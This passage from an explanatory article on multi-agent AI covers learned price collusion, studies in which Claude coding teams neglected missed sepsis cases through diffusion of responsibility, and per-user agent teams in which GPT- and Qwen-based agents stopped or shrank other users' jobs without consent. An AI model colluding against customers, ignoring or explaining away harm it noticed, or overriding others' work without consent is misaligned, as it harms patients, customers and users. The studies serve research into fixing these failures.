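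Zai and Berry measure the damage with the price of collusion:

price of collusion = social welfare under competition / social welfare under collusion

Social welfare is the providers' revenue plus the customers' gain, which is the value of the service to them minus their fees and their losses from congestion. Without congestion, welfare is 0.5 under competition and 0.375 under full collusion, so the price of collusion, the ratio of the two, is 1.33.

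Congestion can reverse this result. When two new providers shared a band and the established provider was absent, the learned behavior had a price of collusion of about 0.886, so total welfare was about 13% higher than under competition. At a price of 0, too many customers crowd onto the band, and a higher price keeps some of them away. The model's equations give these values for a shared band of size 1:

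| Price | Customers' gain | Providers' revenue | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

A price of 1/3 maximizes total welfare and equals the marginal-cost toll on a congested road. But each price increase hurts customers, even when total welfare rises. A designer who adds customers' gain to G would set the price at 1/3 instead of 1/2, and would still have to decide whether to return some of the revenue to them.

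### When safety is nobody's job

Teams of language models can produce bad results even when their members don't conflict. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents trained to behave well individually can still act badly as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens in *Aligning AI Teams*.

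In the main test, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. The goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and the budget allows the program to treat at most 14.

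In some runs a single agent did the whole task, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model as the single agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

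On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. So a model with a small gap on one task may not have a small gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. Coders in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely than coders working alone to run the finished program on real data, which would have shown that it was missing patients. Those that did notice the problem were less likely to fix it, and more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Unlike the lazy agents in simulated teams, which do little work of any kind, these coders completed their assignments but neglected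 the overall result.

The researchers then changed how the team was organized. The table shows how much the share of sepsis cases caught rose compared with the basic team, averaged over the five models. The last column estimates how much of that gain came from agents testing the whole program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain, percentage points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
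|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each coder's decisions more cautious. The combination was the most reliable on both tasks, although with Opus 4.6 the news team remained 8 points behind the single agent.

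The gains are good evidence that organization matters, because the researchers chose which arrangement each run used. It is less certain that the gains came from agents testing and fixing the program, because the researchers only observed these behaviors. On the news task, the behaviors accounted for just 16% of the gap, which could be chance. The gains also had a drawback, since a program that catches more sepsis cases usually treats more patients and costs more.

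The experiment involved no reward training. The developer had already trained each model individually, and the researchers formed the teams with prompts.

### One agent for each user

The coders in that experiment had common goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had no common goal. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a release. In each of 77 scenarios, the study compared a team with one agent per user to a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table shows results in percent for teams whose agents could message one another.

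| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue, share of best possible value | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, the researchers checked whether the result respected one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator respected the request about twice as often as the teams did.

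The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents in larger teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as the number of users rose from 4 to 16. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a shared reward for total value could teach agents to override one another's users.

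In the clinic, agents often failed to use information they had. When the facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some patients. For 80% of those patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but nobody had made the booking. In the group orders, nearly every request reached the agent that finalized the order, but that agent had often not read the request before finalizing.

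The remedy that worked depended on the cause. With the computing budget, the teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once an extra agent directed the others and ranked jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. For group orders, letting only a lead agent finalize them made no difference, but blocking the final step until the agent had read its messages helped. In reruns of failed Opus 5 orders, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% with no changes.

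Besides having clear responsibility, the coordinator has the advantage of receiving every user's request directly, so the comparison can't show how much of a team's loss comes from missing information and how much from poor cooperation. As in the study of coding teams, the researchers used existing models and did not train them with rewards.

### Which failures better credit can correct

One way to tell these failures apart is to imagine a single planner with complete information that maximizes the same G. If the planner would cause the same harm, the fault is in G. A planner that maximizes the total rate gives every time slot to link 1. Moving one slot from link 1 to link 2 lowers that slot's contribution from 4 to 1, so an accurate difference reward teaches link 2 to stay silent, and does so sooner than a noisy shared reward would.

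The designer has to correct the objective first. Credit assignment is useful after that because fair objectives can be hard for agents to learn. In Yu and colleagues' Wi-Fi simulation, the badly placed access point got a reasonable share only after every other access point received a penalty based on the harm it might have caused.

A planner for the two sellers would also choose the collusive price, because G leaves out the customers. Better credit assignment would again make the result worse, since it would show each seller that undercutting reduces the group's revenue. The fix is to add the customers' gain to G. The sellers have no reason to do this, so a regulator or another authority would have to require it and estimate the customers' gain, which doesn't appear in the sellers' accounts.

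The sepsis team is different, because a single agent with the same instructions usually did better. Credit assignment could help when responsibility is unclear like this, if the final score includes missed patients. Suppose a coder runs the whole program, finds an error and raises the share of cases caught from 40% to 90%. A trainer could replay the run without that check and credit the coder with the gain of 50 percentage points.

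But if two coders both run the check, each gets a difference reward of 0, like the two interchangeable robots. Each could then learn to leave it to the other. Naming a safety lead avoids this problem and needs no training. Neither study tested whether training with better credit assignment would work as well.

When agents serve different users, a trainer has no G from which to calculate any agent's credit until the users agree on how to value their requests against one another, or someone with authority sets those values. For the computing budget, the users had not agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues set the job values themselves.
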